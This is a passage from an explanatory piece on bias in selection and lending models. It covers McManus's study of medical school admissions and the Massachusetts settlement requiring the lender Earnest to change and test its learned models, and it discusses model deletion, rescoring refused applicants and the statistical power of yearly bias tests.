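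*The selection of medical students at British universities in 1996 and 1997* (McManus, 1998) analysed nearly 93,000 applications from about 19,000 people. It gives separate figures for St George's, alongside estimates from earlier studies. Each figure in the table is the odds of success for white applicants divided by the odds for minority applicants, so 1 means equal odds.

| Year | Ratio at St George's | 95 per cent confidence interval |
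|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.17 | 0.78 to 1.77 |
| 1992 | 1.85 | 1.23 to 2.83 |
| 1996 | 1.47 | 1.07 to 2.04 |
| 1997 | 1.91 | 1.29 to 2.81 |

At the 1997 ratio, if a minority applicant had a 30 per cent chance of an offer, a white applicant with a similar record would have had about a 45 per cent chance. St George's was then near the middle of the 27 schools, whose ratios ranged from 0.97 to 3.85.

These figures were produced by different methods. The 1991 estimate compares applicants by surname, while the 1992 estimate comes from other researchers. They measured entry to the school instead of offers and accounted for little besides exam grades, and McManus doubted their results. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the apparent rise from 1991 to 1997 may be due to chance. But the figures are no evidence that scrapping the program led to equal results, and nobody can calculate a comparable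 ratio for the years when it was running.

Nationally, white applicants' odds of getting at least one offer in 1996 and 1997 were about 2.85 times those of minority applicants with similar records. McManus calculated a ratio of 2.13 for 1991. The later figure accounts for more differences between applicants, so the increase does not prove that the gap grew, but the two figures give no sign of steady progress.

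McManus calls this gap a disadvantage rather than discrimination because the data left out much of what selectors saw, including earlier exam results, teachers' predictions, references and interviews. Scottish applicants offered a partial check because they already had their final school results when they applied, so selectors did not have to rely on predictions. Among 1,225 of them, minority applicants still had about half the odds of an offer. But only 156 of these applicants belonged to ethnic minorities, so the estimate is imprecise.

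Women did much better than in the 1980s. With similar records, their odds of an offer were 1.64 times men's in 1996 and 1.50 times in 1997. McManus also tested whether race and sex had a combined effect beyond their separate ones, which Collier's two runs of the program could not isolate. Compared with white men, white women had 1.65 times the odds of an offer and non-white men 0.40 times. If the two effects were independent, non-white women would have had 0.66 times the odds (1.65 × 0.40). Their actual figure was slightly lower, at 0.57, but the difference was barely significant.

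Medical schools changed in many ways over this period, so these trends can't be attributed to the St George's case. The clearest result of the Commission's work is that researchers could measure the trends.

The PSAT settlement is a rare case in which the remedy's effect could be checked, because average scores for boys and girls were available before and after the change. There seems to be no comparable follow-up for Amoco, Montgomery Ward or Allstate. Without records of race, even Amoco and Montgomery Ward themselves would have had trouble finding out whether dropping ZIP codes from their credit card scoring narrowed the gap. Allstate's new formula may have reduced the difference in prices, but the agreement alone does not show that it did.

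### Changing or deleting a learned model

Massachusetts announced a settlement with the student lender Earnest on 10 July 2025, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. The state alleged that Earnest had scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate at their college, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denied breaking the law.

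The settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes several problems familiar from older cases. Until 2018, Earnest had no written policy on when staff could override the models' recommendations. When the true reason for a refusal was missing from a drop-down menu, staff allegedly chose a different reason for the letter. Earnest also rejected non-citizens without a green card before considering whether they could repay.

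Earnest's model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen. The state alleged that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate decisions made about refinancing. Like Franglen's program, such a model can reproduce bias in the decisions it copies.

Earnest may no longer use the college default rate or a college's rank in any model. It must also make sure that no model replicates the old green card rule. This requirement is broader than a ban on one input, because a learned model could approximate the rule from other data, such as the length of an applicant's American credit history. The company must retrain or otherwise change its models where necessary to comply with the law.

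Retraining may not remove the influence of college default rates, which can return through proxies if the new model learns from Earnest's past decisions. Training it on repayments would only partly help, because Earnest has repayment records only for people it accepted.

The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes required companies to delete models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models built with users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled those users. A 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required it to delete images collected for its face recognition system and any models derived from them. The Commission alleged that the system had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters and that such errors were more common in Black and Asian communities.

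Deletion works best when a company should never have had the data. A lender usually has a right to its loan records, and if it deletes a biased model and trains another on the same records in the same way, the new model will probably behave much like the old one. A regulator would also need to trace any other models trained on the deleted model's decisions. At Earnest, deleting only the refinancing model would have left the model for new loans in place.

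### Rescoring past applicants and testing again

Amoco had to offer cards to qualified people it had refused, which would be easy to do with a fixed scorecard. The company could rescore everyone with a neutral area rating and contact those who now passed. With a learned model, who passes depends on which replacement the lender chooses.

Suppose a lender refused 1,000 people and has two new models that are equally accurate and have equally small gaps between groups. Each model would accept 300 of these people, but only 180 would be accepted by both, and another 240 would be accepted by just one. A regulator could require the lender to choose a model before seeing whom it accepts, or to make an offer to all 420 people whom at least one model accepts. The offers would also need to allow for changes in people's finances since they applied.

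Earnest does not have to rescore anyone. Its $2.5 million goes to Massachusetts, which can choose to use the money to compensate borrowers. The settlement makes rescoring easier in future cases, because Earnest must record each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used it and the final decision. For loans it makes, it must also record the price and repayment history. It must keep records of its decisions for four years.

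The company must list its models at least once a year, along with their training data, settings, dates of use and test results. It must test them for unfair lending every year and after certain events, such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. Staff must be able to report concerns about bias without repercussions to a team that oversees the models, whereas William Evans had no such team to report to at St George's.

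Yearly tests can miss a real gap in acceptance rates if a lender has few applicants. Suppose 400 Black and 1,600 white people apply each year, and the lender accepts 58 per cent of the Black applicants and 62 per cent of the white ones on average. A test with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm has only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting that 4-point gap from one year's records. Combining four years of records raises the chance to more than 80 per cent, provided the model has stayed much the same. These figures assume the lender knows every applicant's race.

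The settlement does not set an acceptable size for the gap or a method for measuring it, so the tests' value depends heavily on what the Attorney General's office asks to see. The office can demand the underlying data on Massachusetts customers. Earnest accepted these duties under state consumer protection law, so the removal of the effects test from Regulation B in July 2026 did not by itself end them.

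Earnest had up to 330 days, until about June 2026, to review its lending, correct any problems and send its first report. It must then report every year for three years. The settlement does not require it to publish any of this, and the state must keep the company's confidential information private, so borrowers may never learn whether the gap has narrowed.
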